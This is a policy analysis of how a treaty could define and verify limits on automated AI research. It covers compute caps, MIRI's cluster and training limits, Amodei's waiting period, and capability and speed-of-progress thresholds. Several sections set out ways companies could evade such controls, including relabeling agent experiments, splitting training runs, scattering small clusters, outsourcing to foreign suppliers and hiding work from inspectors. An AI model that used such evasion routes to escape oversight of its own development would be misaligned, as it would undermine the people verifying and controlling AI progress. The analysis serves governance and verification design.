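> Restricted research by AI agents is lawful if a named, qualified employee has approved a written list of the experiments before they begin. No employee may approve more than 20 experiments a day. A laboratory loses this protection if its approvers miss more than a quarter of the inspectors' test cases.

Inspectors could check nearly all of this from records and tests. An approver could spend up to 24 minutes on each experiment. But a company that wanted to run 10,000 experiments a day would need 500 qualified approvers, and most companies would run fewer experiments instead. Much of the rule's effect would therefore come from slowing the research, regardless of how well the approvers did their job.

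## Defining the ban by share of computing power

A daily cap on approvals slows automated research because people run out of time. A treaty could slow it more directly by limiting the computing power it uses. Agents and their experiments both run on chips, and inspectors can count chips more easily than they can judge decisions. The limit could be a percentage of a company's computing power, a fixed amount of computing, or a sum of money.

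### What to count

Suppose a company has 100,000 chips, and a treaty lets it use at most 5% of them for automated AI research. Its agents use 2,000 chips for inference, which covers all their reading, planning and code-writing. The experiments they order use another 30,000. If the cap covers only the agents' inference, the company is at 2% and complies. If the cap also covers the experiments, the company is at 32%, more than six times the limit.

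A cap that ignored experiments would miss most of the computing that research uses. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, most of OpenAI's computing in 2024 went to experiments. Inspectors can identify agents' inference from the accounts that request it, but "ordering" an experiment is ambiguous when an agent writes the code and an employee starts the job. Drafters could count any experiment that an agent designed or launched, though inspectors would then need records of who designed each one.

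The treaty also has to specify whose total computing power the research's share is measured against. If all this research takes place at one site with 40,000 chips, in a country with 2 million, it could use all of the site's chips and still use at most 2% of the country's.

| Total used | Agents' inference only | Inference and experiments |
|---|---|---|
| The site, 40,000 chips | 5% | 80% |
| The company, 100,000 chips | 2% | 32% |
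| The company after doubling its fleet, 200,000 chips | 1% | 16% |
| The country, 2 million chips | 0.1% | 1.6% |

The research is the same in every row. When the company doubles its fleet to serve more customers, both of its shares halve, and it could then double its automated research without raising either share above its original level. If a cloud provider with 900,000 chips bought the company, the combined share would be 3.2%, and a clear violation would become lawful even though the research had not changed. A national total suits a treaty between states, but 5% of 2 million chips is 100,000 chips, and a government could allocate all of them to one laboratory.

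A share also needs a period. If the treaty used a yearly average, the company could devote its entire fleet to automated research for 18 days and still comply. And if the treaty simply counted chips, the company could lower its share by buying old, slow ones. A more careful cap might read:

> In any week, AI agents and the experiments they design or launch may use no more than 5% of the computing capacity that the company owns or rents, adjusted for the speed of each chip.

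Chan and colleagues include the distribution of computing power among their metrics. They think companies could track it fairly easily, and they consider it a promising candidate for confidential reports to governments. A company could also publish a percentage without revealing how many chips it has, though inspectors would still need the two amounts behind it to check it.

### Fixed limits

An absolute limit doesn't grow with the company. If the treaty allowed each company 5,000 chips for automated research, the company in the example would start with the same allowance as under the 5% cap, but doubling its fleet wouldn't raise its allowance. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposed an absolute limit for advanced AI in general. For automated research, an absolute limit is more suitable than a share because the danger depends on how much research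 the agents do, not on how many customers the company serves.

A company could get around a fixed limit by splitting into ten subsidiaries with 5,000 chips each, so the limit would have to apply to everything under common ownership. A government could still get around that rule by licensing many separate companies, so the treaty would also need a national limit.

Like MIRI's cap on training runs, a fixed limit would become looser as software improves. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares two models of similar ability. Meta's Llama 3.1 took 30.84 million chip-hours to train, while the Chinese company DeepSeek reported 2.788 million for DeepSeek-V3, on inferior chips. Some people doubt DeepSeek's figure. But if agents made their own experiments more efficient by a similar factor, 5,000 chips would do the work that once took 55,000. The parties would have to lower the limit regularly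 and would argue each time about how much more efficient research had become.

### Limits on spending

Money is a convenient measure because it combines different kinds of chips in one figure, and auditors already know how to check accounts. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices. A treaty could cap that median.

A fixed spending limit would soon be out of date. Median daily spending on coding agents at OpenAI was just over $600 in mid-August, before it reached $2,400. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* found that growth had been almost as fast earlier. According to OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work*, median use in the research department, measured by how much text the agents produced, was 56 times higher in June 2026 than in November 2025, which means it doubled about every five weeks.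 Another six months of monthly doubling would take the median from $2,400 to over $150,000 a day. Spending probably won't rise that far, but drafters could hardly expect a number chosen during a year of negotiations to make sense at the end.

Measuring use at list prices causes a second problem, because the company sets those prices itself. If OpenAI halved the prices it charges outside customers, its researchers' reported use would also halve, with no change in the research. A cap on the median would also leave half of the researchers with no limit. The August figure counts only inference, so it leaves out the chips that run the agents' experiments.

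Chan and colleagues propose a broader measure, the capital share of research spending, which compares a company's spending on things such as computing with its spending on people. A researcher paid $600,000 a year costs $2,400 for each of 250 working days. At OpenAI's November figure, that researcher's agents would account for half of the combined cost, up from a fifth in August. The capital share is useful for showing a trend, but as a legal limit it would be easy to manipulate, since a company could lower its share by paying larger bonuses. A laboratory where people directed every experiment could also exceed the limit, because large experiments are expensive.

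### How much computing a new idea needs

A cap slows research only if the research needs more computing power than the cap allows. The finding about small clusters that Scher cites comes from *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025). Barnett, who works at MIRI, cataloged 36 technical advances that Meta used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek used in DeepSeek-V3. All of them concern pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns general patterns from a very large amount of data.

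For each advance, Barnett used the original paper to estimate the total floating-point operations (FLOP) in its experiments and the speed of the hardware that ran them. These figures correspond to two caps a regulator could set, one on how many operations a laboratory performs in a month and one on how much hardware it may own and use.

Half of the advances would have been possible under a cap equal to the computing that trained GPT-2, a 2019 language model, and about half with no more than eight H100s. The inventors of the transformer, the network design that Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 are based on, trained all their models on a single machine whose eight chips together had less than a tenth of the speed of one H100. Barnett concludes that caps on computing alone probably wouldn't slow this kind of progress dramatically.

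A cap on operations and a cap on hardware would stop different research. Nine of the advances needed a negligible number of operations, mostly because they were ways of dividing work among many chips, which researchers can test in a short run. But one of those nine used hardware as fast as nearly 500 H100s, so a cap on hardware would have stopped it even though a cap on operations would have allowed it.

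Barnett's estimates leave out failed experiments, later tests at larger scale, and unpublished work at companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. If testing an idea takes 10^21 FLOP and one idea in fifty works, each success takes 5 × 10^22 FLOP on average, counting the failures. But researchers with less computing power would have used it more carefully, so the estimates don't show the minimum that each advance required.

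The finding about eight H100s is also weaker than the one about operations, because Barnett could give a hardware speed for only 23 of the 36 advances. Of those 23, 13 fit within eight H100s. Six of the advances without a hardware speed each used more than 10^23 FLOP, which would take eight H100s over a year at 40% of their full speed. The operations estimates cover all 36 advances, and 18 of them are below 10^21 FLOP.

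Newer advances have used more computing power. Among those that used a significant number of operations, the operations used per advance grew about 2.5-fold a year. If the trends continue, the median advance in 2028 will need hardware equivalent to about 1,000 H100s, and a cap at that level might slow progress.

There is also evidence that small experiments can miss the most valuable ideas. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) compares how much computing older and newer methods needed to train small models to the same performance. An LSTM, a common design before the transformer, needed 7.9 times as much computing as a transformer to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times as much to reach a better one. The paper estimates that, at the scale of large training runs in 2023, the switch to an early form of the transformer cut the computing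 needed by a factor of 352.

Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the transformer and a better balance between model size and data account for 88% of the efficiency gains they could explain, measured on a logarithmic scale, where each tenfold gain counts equally. The advantage of both grows with scale, so a laboratory that could run only small tests might have thought either one was minor. The researchers therefore think that limits on computing could substantially slow progress.

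The largest models in the study had fewer than 30 million parameters, so the factor of 352 is an extrapolation, and small errors in the measured trend could change it a lot. The study also didn't cover reinforcement learning or better tools for agents, which may behave differently.

These findings are compatible with Barnett's. The transformer took little computing power to invent, but its full value appeared only in large models. Under a strict cap, agents could therefore keep producing ideas but would struggle to tell which ones mattered. However, a cap on automated research doesn't apply to people. The company in the example could let its agents test thousands of ideas on 3,000 chips and have employees design and launch the large follow-up tests on the other 95,000. Some drafters would call this a loophole, but others might be satisfied because people would decide which large tests to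 run.

### The 16-chip line

MIRI's draft agreement contains the most exact hardware limit of this kind, prohibiting any cluster larger than 16 H100s, or the equivalent in other chips, outside monitored facilities. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000 in 2025. The limit applies whatever the chips are used for, so inspectors wouldn't have to decide whether a job was research.

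To compare different chips, *Article II* uses a unit called total processing performance (TPP):

> TPP = 2 × trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second × bits in each number

An H100 performs 495 trillion multiply-and-add steps a second on 16-bit numbers. Each step counts as two operations, which makes 990 trillion FLOP per second. Multiplying 990 by 16 bits gives a total processing performance (TPP) of 15,840, so 16 chips have a total of 253,440. The formula includes the number of bits because many chips work twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, and would otherwise seem twice as powerful when rated on 8-bit numbers.

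Any two inspectors with the chips' specifications would get the same total for a given set of chips, but they might disagree about which chips to include. MIRI counts chips as one cluster if they are in the same place, if the connections between machines carry more than 25 gigabits a second in total, or if they are networked to work together. Two standard servers with eight H100s each are exactly at the limit and therefore allowed, but three in the same building exceed it. If three professors in one university building each bought a server, they would apparently have created a restricted cluster, even if they worked independently.

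The definition may also be too narrow. Suppose a company puts 16 H100s in each of 100 cities. The connections between cities are slow, so each cluster runs its own agents and tests its own ideas. Once a day, the agents exchange a few pages of results. The company has 1,600 H100s working toward one goal, but it could argue that the clusters aren't working "together" because no single job runs on more than one of them. The drafters could close this gap by counting all the chips that one owner uses for related research toward a single total.

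A cluster at the limit can support a lot of research. Running at 40% of full speed, 16 H100s perform 10^21 FLOP in about 44 hours, and half of the advances in Barnett's catalog took less computation than that. In a year they perform about 2 × 10^23 FLOP, more than the published experiments behind 35 of the 36 advances used, although some of those experiments also needed many more chips at once. The limit would therefore do little by itself to stop agents from looking for new methods. MIRI relies on the research ban in *Article VIII* for that.

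### Ways around a cap

The company in the example has to cut its automated research from 32,000 chips to 5,000. The easiest way to appear to comply would be to keep running the same research and describe 27,000 chips' worth of experiments as human-directed. Scher describes programs that classify a job by its power draw, its memory use and the organization running it. These programs might distinguish training from inference, but an experiment uses the same electricity whether a person or an agent designed it.

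Drafters could remove the incentive to relabel experiments by capping all of them, whether a human or an AI ordered them. Inspectors would find such a cap much easier to check. But a 5% cap on all experiments would stop most human research too, since experiments took most of OpenAI's computing power even in 2024.

Companies can move computing between uses quickly. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI placed new security restrictions on its Astra model. Over the following week, the computing assigned to reinforcement learning on models of that class fell by 59.2%, and increased use by other models offset about 85% of the fall. A treaty that capped agents' research would probably have a similar effect, with most of the freed chips going to whatever research remained legal, although this example covers only one week at one company, and OpenAI wasn't evading anything.

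A laboratory could also get around a cap by hiring research agents from another AI developer, which would record the work as ordinary customer service. The laboratory's own total would then leave out the 2,000 chips used for inference. The treaty could assign all computing to the customer who gives the instructions and require suppliers to report it, but a supplier in a country outside the treaty wouldn't have to comply. Rented chips create another problem, because they lower the percentage for both the cloud provider and its customer if both include them in their total computing.

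Finally, a company or government could move the work to machines that inspectors don't know about. Scher considers secret data centers the most difficult challenge for verifying a research ban, partly because inference needs relatively few chips. The company could also hide work on declared chips. If inspectors couldn't explain 3% of its fleet's working time, the unexplained time would be equivalent to 3,000 chips, enough for all of the agents' inference in the example. The experiments would be harder to hide because they need ten times as many chips.

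## Defining the ban by the training of a successor model

A company can switch chips from serving customers to running experiments within an hour, so inspectors who enforce a cap on computing have to watch constantly. Training a new model, by contrast, ends on a particular day, and researchers first use that model to help build the next one some time later. A treaty could forbid or delay either event without restricting everyday research.

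### Why events are easier to check

When training ends, a standard program can turn the file containing the model's parameters into a hash, a short string of characters. Changing a single parameter changes the hash, but nobody can reconstruct the parameters from it. A company could therefore report the hash of every new model without revealing how the model works. Inspectors could later check whether the model running on the research computers was one the company had reported.

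Inspectors would also have far fewer cases to examine. A company that runs 10,000 workloads a week may finish only a few leading models a year, so inspectors could study each one closely and would have little trouble with false alarms. Because a large training run takes weeks, they could arrive before it ended.

The treaty would have to specify which event matters. Public release is the easiest to notice, but it comes late. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) warned that using an unreleased model within the company could be unacceptably dangerous, as could even storing its parameters, because somebody might steal them. *Beware delaying public deployment* advises against delaying release unless companies also delay development and internal use. One of its examples is Anthropic, which kept Claude Mythos from the public for over four months. That kind of delay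 doesn't by itself stop the company's own researchers from using the model.

The start of a large training run comes before the new model's first use in research and is fairly easy to detect, because the run draws so much power. The first use is harder to detect, but it is when one generation of models starts to improve the next, which is what people worry about most.

### Amodei's waiting period

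On November 30, 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a limit on first use. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlines an American law with five parts: risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators stationed inside companies, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and a broader slowdown in frontier AI. Treaty drafters could copy the speed limit almost unchanged.

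Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, a response from the forecasters at the AI Futures Project, quotes the central passage, in which Amodei describes recursive self-improvement as a spectrum. At one end, companies have for years used models to speed up the arithmetic on their chips and to write code that filters data. At the other, a model would build its successor, and that successor the next, without any human intervention or understanding. Amodei wants "a principled way to draw a line" between these extremes. He suggests a delay, initially 60 to 90 days, before anyone could use a significantly more capable frontier model to improve future ones. A qualified agency could make the delay much longer.

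Anthropic is trying a 14-day version of such a ban on itself. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that Amodei may lengthen it, and that he thinks even a limited delay will keep a new model from immediately starting on the next generation. The trial began a few weeks after Anthropic said it had met its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research, according to Constantin's *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (2026).

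The law and the trial use different words, and each difference would matter to an inspector.

| | Proposed law | Anthropic's trial | What a treaty would have to define |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 60 to 90 days at first | 14 days | Who may change it, and on what evidence |
| Models that must wait | Frontier models with "significantly greater capabilities" | Each model that "advances the frontier of capabilities" | "Frontier", "significantly", and which earlier model to compare with |
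| Start of the wait | After training | After training | When training is over |
| Forbidden use | To "enhance the capabilities" of later models | Research "aimed at improving" them | "Use", and whether purpose or effect counts |
| Later models concerned | Frontier models | All AI models | Whether small experimental models count |
| Who must wait | Apparently everyone | Anthropic | Whether customers and partners must wait too |
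| Work that may go ahead | Anything that doesn't enhance capabilities, such as safety and security work | Safety and security work | What qualifies as safety or security |

The proposed law's second "frontier" may be a mistake. Researchers test most ideas on small models, so a new Claude could spend the 60 days using small models to invent training methods. The company could then apply the best methods to a large model on day 61 and argue that it had obeyed the law. The trial's wording avoids this problem because it covers research on future models of any size.

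Public access can cause a similar problem. If Anthropic sold access to a new model during its 14 days, OpenAI's researchers could immediately use that model to improve their own. The proposed law seems to forbid this, but Anthropic would have to find out what its customers were doing. A simpler rule would keep the model off the market until the wait was over. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026), which summarizes the trial, confirms that safety and security staff may use the new model throughout the 14 days. Inspectors would therefore find it running on Anthropic's computers from the first day and would have to work out who was using it for what.

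### When the clock starts

Companies save copies of a model, called checkpoints, throughout training, and often keep training a model after its first release, so "after training" could mean several different dates. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026), posted on the forum LessWrong a few weeks before Amodei's essay, deals with this better. It proposes starting a waiting period for each checkpoint when the developer files the checkpoint's hash with an auditor. Until that period ends, the developer could use the checkpoint only for safety testing and further training. Further training would be allowed because banning it would encourage developers to save fewer checkpoints for testing.

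Under this version, inspectors would only have to confirm that ordinary researchers' accounts can't access the new model, without judging the purpose of research. But a company couldn't use its best model to repair its own security. For emergencies, annawang would let the auditor release one named checkpoint to deal with one specific incident.

In the same proposal, annawang suggests comparing each new model with the last one that completed a wait, rather than with the one immediately before it. Suppose a model must wait if it is at least 10% better than the model it is compared with, on whatever scale the parties use. A company starts from a model that has completed a wait and makes a series of models, each 4% better than the one before. If each is compared with the one before, none has to wait, although the fifth is 22% better than the starting model. Under annawang's rule, the third has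 to wait because it is 12% better than the starting model.

Even this careful version only delays the use of new checkpoints. If a company files a checkpoint every day and the wait is 60 days, its researchers can switch to a newer checkpoint every day after the first two months, always working with a model that is 60 days old.

### How much time a wait would buy

Häggström (2026) argues in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that the 14-day trial is absurdly short. If six more generations of Claude would produce an AI that Anthropic could no longer stop, and all progress halted during each trial, the trials would delay that AI by 6 × 14 = 84 days. Häggström considers both assumptions generous.

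The same calculation for a 60-day wait gives 360 days. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress and got about a third of that. For the 14-day wait, they got 37 days. The delays are short because research continues during each wait, using the best model whose own wait is over, which is only slightly behind the newest one.

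Suppose a new model makes research 20% faster. During a 60-day wait, a company using the old model does work that would have taken 50 days with the new one, so it loses 10 days. If the new model doubles the speed of research, the company loses 30 days. A waiting period therefore slows research little while models improve in small steps and more if they start to improve in large ones, which is roughly what a safety measure should do.

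Lifland is more favorable than Häggström. In the AI Futures Project's modeling, a wait of 60 to 90 days postpones the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. A 14-day wait postpones them by about two weeks and four weeks, respectively. These figures are very uncertain, and they aren't independent of Gould and Bostock's, since both come from the same group's model. Lifland also assumed that the wait would start in January 2027 and apply to every incremental improvement. A law that covered only "significantly" better models would delay automation less, and the vague word would also lead to disputes.

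Lifland's modeling also suggests that the choice of event matters. Anthropic has postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The model estimates that this delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because research continues in the meantime, though Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. A 14-day wait before first use delays dangerous capabilities more, at least if the company repeats it for later generations. Amodei calls the training postponement "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and it may be for Anthropic's competitive position.

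Some of the criticism is about Anthropic, not the definition. Häggström objects that Amodei won't adopt the longer wait unless competitors do the same, and thinks a company that might destroy the world should take any delay it can get. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, attacks the strategy behind the proposal. Anthropic hopes to raise the industry's safety standards by staying in the lead, but its lead also pushes others to race, and Mowshowitz considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate".

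Amodei argues in his essay that a pause is infeasible and undesirable and that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, but he says Anthropic would stop if he ever came to believe that nobody could build it safely. Lifland disagrees and wants years of slowdown, which would probably require a deal with China. A treaty would at least resolve Häggström's complaint about competitors, because every company in the participating countries would have to wait equally long. It could also require a much longer wait. An earlier version of the idea from the AI Futures Project, quoted by annawang, would allow only models at least nine months old to help with AI research.

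### Training limits in MIRI's agreement

MIRI's draft agreement regulates the training run itself. A run below 10^22 FLOP needs no permission. For a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a company has to report it in advance and get approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. The agreement bans training above 10^24 FLOP, except for special runs that its technical body can authorize.

These limits are low by current standards. Training DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, three times the limit of 10^24. A cluster of 16 H100s, the largest that MIRI would leave unmonitored, could complete a run of 10^22 FLOP in about a week at full speed, or 18 days at a more realistic 40% of that speed. A run of 10^24 FLOP would take it about five years at 40%.

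Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what the finished model can do, but nobody can confidently predict that before training, so they use computing as a proxy. They cite as a precedent the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, in which the United States and the Soviet Union capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. The cap at least somewhat hindered the development of larger warheads. Scher and colleagues add that numerical caps in general prevent disputes over how to interpret vaguer wording.

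The limit is both too broad and too narrow as a definition of automated AI research. It bans a large training run that people designed from start to finish, but does not cover a small model that AI agents designed, trained and tested by themselves. MIRI accepts the first result because it wants to stop all large-scale training, and relies on its separate ban on certain research topics to deal with the second.

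By mid-2025, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP, and anyone can download many of them for free. Scher and colleagues think governments can't stop people from using these models but can stop large modifications. The agreement therefore treats any further training of a model that predates it as "post-training" and bans post-training above 10^23 FLOP. For DeepSeek-V3, that limit is about 3% of the compute used to train the original.

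### What counts as a new model

Whether a model is a successor depends partly on what its developers meant it to do, which an inspector can't observe, so a treaty needs a physical test. The most obvious test, whether the parameters have changed, is too broad because it would count even slight retraining to correct a spelling mistake in a chatbot's answers as making a new model.

European law has a rule for slight retraining, which is called fine-tuning. The EU's AI Act imposes duties on the provider of a general-purpose model, so the European Commission had to decide when a company that modifies somebody else's model becomes a provider itself. Its guidelines of July 2025 set the threshold at one third of the computing used to train the original. If the original took 3 × 10^24 FLOP, a company that uses more than 10^24 FLOP to modify it becomes responsible for the modification.

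The Commission chose this fraction to assign responsibility, and it would work badly as a limit on danger. DeepSeek made its reasoning model R1 by training V3 further, which made it much better at mathematics and programming. Scher and colleagues estimate that R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP in total and V3 about 3 × 10^24. On those figures, the extra training was almost exactly one third of the original, so rounding alone could put it well above or below the threshold. The fraction also permits larger changes to larger models. For an original that took 3 × 10^26 FLOP, a third is 10^26, a hundred times MIRI's limit for an entire new model. If successive changes didn't add up, a company could make four of 30% each, using more compute than the original training, and the result would still legally be the same model.

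A definition that counts only training can miss most of the computing used to make a distilled model. In distillation, a large model writes text or solves problems, and developers train a smaller model on the results. By the usual rules of thumb, a model with 100 billion parameters needs about 2 × 10^23 FLOP to write a trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Training a model with 10 billion parameters on that text takes only about 6 × 10^22 FLOP. MIRI's definition of a training run covers only the smaller model's training, because writing text doesn't change any parameters. The AI Act's preamble also counts the production of synthetic training data, which brings the total to about 2.6 × 10^23 FLOP.

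The waiting period may also fail to cover distilled models. A distilled model is usually weaker than its teacher, the model it was trained to imitate. It may be no better than the model the company's agents already use, in which case the waiting period would not apply. But if it costs a tenth as much to run, the company can run ten times as many research agents on the same budget. Drafters could close this gap by giving a distilled model the same waiting period as its teacher.

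Merging models takes almost no computing. Engineers can average the parameters of several models that share a common origin, and the result is sometimes better than any of them. Averaging ten models with 100 billion parameters each takes about 10^12 operations, a trillionth of MIRI's upper limit. Merging may not count as a training run under the agreement, which defines one as a process that "optimizes" parameters by search or learning. But a merged model would have a new hash, so it couldn't avoid a waiting period that started when a hash was filed.

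Continual learning is harder to cover because training has no end point. Suppose a model updates its own parameters every day as it works, using 5 × 10^20 FLOP a day. The company could call this a single run that never ends, so the waiting period after training would never start. It could also call each day a separate run, too small to report. If inspectors add the days together, the model reaches 10^22 FLOP on day 20 and 10^23 on day 200. The waiting period could work if research agents had to run on a fixed copy whose hash the company had filed, but that would remove much of the benefit of continual learning, at least for research.

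An event-based definition does not cover improvements to the software around an unchanged model, because no training run takes place and the model's hash stays the same. MIRI's list of research subjects does not cover them either. A treaty could require companies to file hashes of that software too, but engineers change it many times a day, and a 60-day wait for each change would stop ordinary maintenance. The definition probably has to leave these improvements to another part of the treaty.

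### Ten runs in place of one

Suppose a company wants a model that takes 2 × 10^24 FLOP to train, twice the limit in MIRI's agreement. It divides the work into ten runs of 2 × 10^23 FLOP, each a fifth of the limit, and starts each run from the parameters the last one produced. The articles that define and limit training in the agreement contain no rule for adding linked runs together.

The company might still lose the argument, because the agreement defines post-training as any run after a model's pretraining, so the second run and all later ones would break the 10^23 limit. The company would answer that it was still pretraining and that, according to MIRI's commentary, the lower limit "is meant to apply" to models older than the agreement. If inspectors rejected that answer, the company could instead do a first run of exactly 10^24 FLOP and ten more of exactly 10^23, which also total 2 ×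 10^24. These runs would be allowed because the agreement bans only runs that exceed the limits.

The company couldn't do this secretly in a declared facility, because inspectors from both countries must approve each run and may refuse. But without a rule on linked runs, a Chinese inspector who refused an American company's sixth run would be blocking something the treaty arguably allows, and the Americans would soon find a reason to refuse a Chinese company's run.

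Training runs below 10^22 FLOP need no approval, and about 200 runs just under that limit add up to the same total. At 40% of full speed, one unmonitored cluster of 16 H100s would need ten years to complete them, but a hundred such clusters in different cities could finish in about five weeks and merge the results. The merged model would probably be worse than one from a single continuous run, but it would get better as methods for training across many sites improved. MIRI's proposal restricts research on those methods for this reason.

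The natural repair is to count a model's ancestors:

> The computing counted for a model is the total used to train it and every model whose parameters or outputs its developers used to build it, counting each ancestor once.

Under this rule, the first five runs reach exactly 10^24 FLOP, and the sixth is illegal. The rule also covers merged and distilled models. It would need a limit on "outputs", because almost any new model will accidentally train on some of the many chatbot-written texts on the internet.

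Inspectors would have to detect a company that lied about a model's ancestry. Comparing hashes wouldn't be enough, because engineers can reorder a network's internal parts, which changes the file but not the model's behavior. The start of the training run is more revealing, because a new model begins with random parameters and at first predicts the next word no better than chance. If a supposedly new model predicts text well in its first minute of training, it has been trained before.

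Adding the training compute of a model's ancestors to its own can stop honest companies from making safety updates. A model that took 9 × 10^23 FLOP to train and gets a safety update of 10^22 FLOP every month reaches the limit after ten updates, and the eleventh is illegal. The technical body could authorize further safety updates, but it would then have to check that each one was really for safety.

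*How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary* treats the limit on single runs as a backstop. Its main restriction is a cap on all the computing a company uses for research and development, which the company can't evade by splitting one run into ten. Inspectors would have to distinguish research computing from other uses of the chips, and the limit on single runs would still restrict some of the research computing they missed.

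## Defining the ban by AI ability or speed of progress

A company that obeys every limit on training runs can still improve its research agents by rewriting the software around them. A treaty could cover this and any other method with a ban based only on results. It could forbid research with models above a stated level of ability, or require a company to stop when its models improve too fast. Inspectors wouldn't have to find out who designed an experiment, but they would need a reliable way to measure ability. Enforcing Amodei's waiting period would also require one, since it applies to "significantly" more capable models.

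### The companies' own thresholds

The leading AI companies have thresholds of this kind in their voluntary safety rules. OpenAI's current Preparedness Framework, from 2025, has two for self-improvement. A model reaches the lower one, High, if it helps each OpenAI researcher as much as a strong mid-career research engineer would, compared with 2024. The essay *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* quotes the definition of the upper one, Critical. A model reaches it by being "a superhuman research-scientist agent" or by causing a "generational" improvement, such as the step from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and keeping this up for several months. If a model reached Critical, OpenAI would have to halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards.

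The first version of OpenAI's framework, from December 2023, had no test of speed. A model could reach the highest level by doing AI research fully autonomously, for example by finding and confirming a way to double computing efficiency. An inspector could at least recognize that event. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was rewriting the framework again by August 2026. OpenAI still used the existing thresholds in September, when its *Path to Astra* rated a model Critical for the first time, though for cybersecurity.

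The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on July 8 also has two alternative criteria. The first is that Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, and the second is that AI progress has accelerated dramatically for reasons that probably include automated research. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework had a similar pair.

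| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison with people | A "superhuman" research scientist | All of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers, at a cost within a factor of five | Any Google team that works on improving AI, at about the same cost |
| Speed of progress | Five times the baseline | Twice the baseline | "Substantially" above the baseline |
| Baseline | 2024 | The rate Anthropic would expect without much help from AI, and the fastest it has seen over at least three model generations | Historical rates |
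| Role of AI | The model causes the improvement | Automation is plausibly a substantial cause | Developers have used AI to speed up the work |

Anthropic's 2025 threshold was two years of progress in one, measured against the average pace from early 2018 to early 2024. The company estimated that this meant roughly a thousandfold increase in effective training computing in a year, a measure that counts better methods as if they were extra chips. The 2026 wording is less definite, with no baseline year and no figure. It also lets Anthropic act on expected as well as observed progress, which helps the company act early, but an inspector would then have only a forecast to check.

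Anthropic also changed what it must do when it reaches a new level. It originally committed to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The current policy requires more monitoring, published risk reports and outside review. It also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". A treaty would remove the concern about acting alone, at least among the countries that joined.

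None of the comparisons with people would be easy to apply. OpenAI doesn't define "superhuman", and no company is likely to have all its researchers stop work to test whether AI can replace them. The word "generational" is also weak, because companies decide when to release a model and what to call it. If OpenAI released ten small improvements, it could argue that none of them was a new generation.

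### How late a doubling comes

Anthropic explains in a footnote that doubling the rate of progress means making two normal years of gains in one. If a company's computing and the efficiency of its methods each triple in a normal year, the two gains multiply to give a ninefold total gain. At double the rate, the company's total gain in one year would be 9 × 9, or 81-fold.

If computing still grows only threefold, better methods have to supply the other 27-fold gain, which is three normal years of research results (3 × 3 × 3) in one year. Research needs both labor and experiments. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) assumes that the two matter equally and that computing for experiments grows no faster than before. Labor then has to speed up by the square of the gain in results, so tripling the results takes nine times the labor. Cotra, who works at METR but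 did not take part in its assessment of Anthropic, gives a range of four to nine times. The figure rises to perhaps ten after several months, because researchers use up the easiest ideas first.

Under the same assumptions, when progress reaches m times its normal rate, the labor needed is

> (2m − 1)²

times the normal amount. For OpenAI's fivefold threshold, that is 81. The assumptions are crude, but they suggest that both companies' thresholds come late. By the time progress has doubled, AI is already doing the equivalent of most of the research labor.

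Drafters could get an earlier warning by choosing a multiple of 1.25, at which labor has slightly more than doubled, but nobody can currently measure progress that precisely.

### Comparing progress with a year that never happened

To show that AI doubled the pace of progress, investigators have to know how fast progress would have been without it. Anthropic's researchers used Claude in 2026, for example, and there is no identical company that went without it to compare them with. Investigators can only compare the present with the past, then try to rule out other causes, such as more chips, more staff or a lucky discovery.

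METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on November 5, is the best attempt so far to measure AI progress. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the method. Anthropic supplied test scores for unreleased models, and METR dated each model from the day most employees could use it. METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score.

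Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the score of Anthropic's models had grown about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval reflects only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other assumptions about how difficulty varies between tasks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of them fitted the data about equally well. When METR included all developers' models, its estimate was 1.4. The difference may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because other developers tune their models more closely to the tests.

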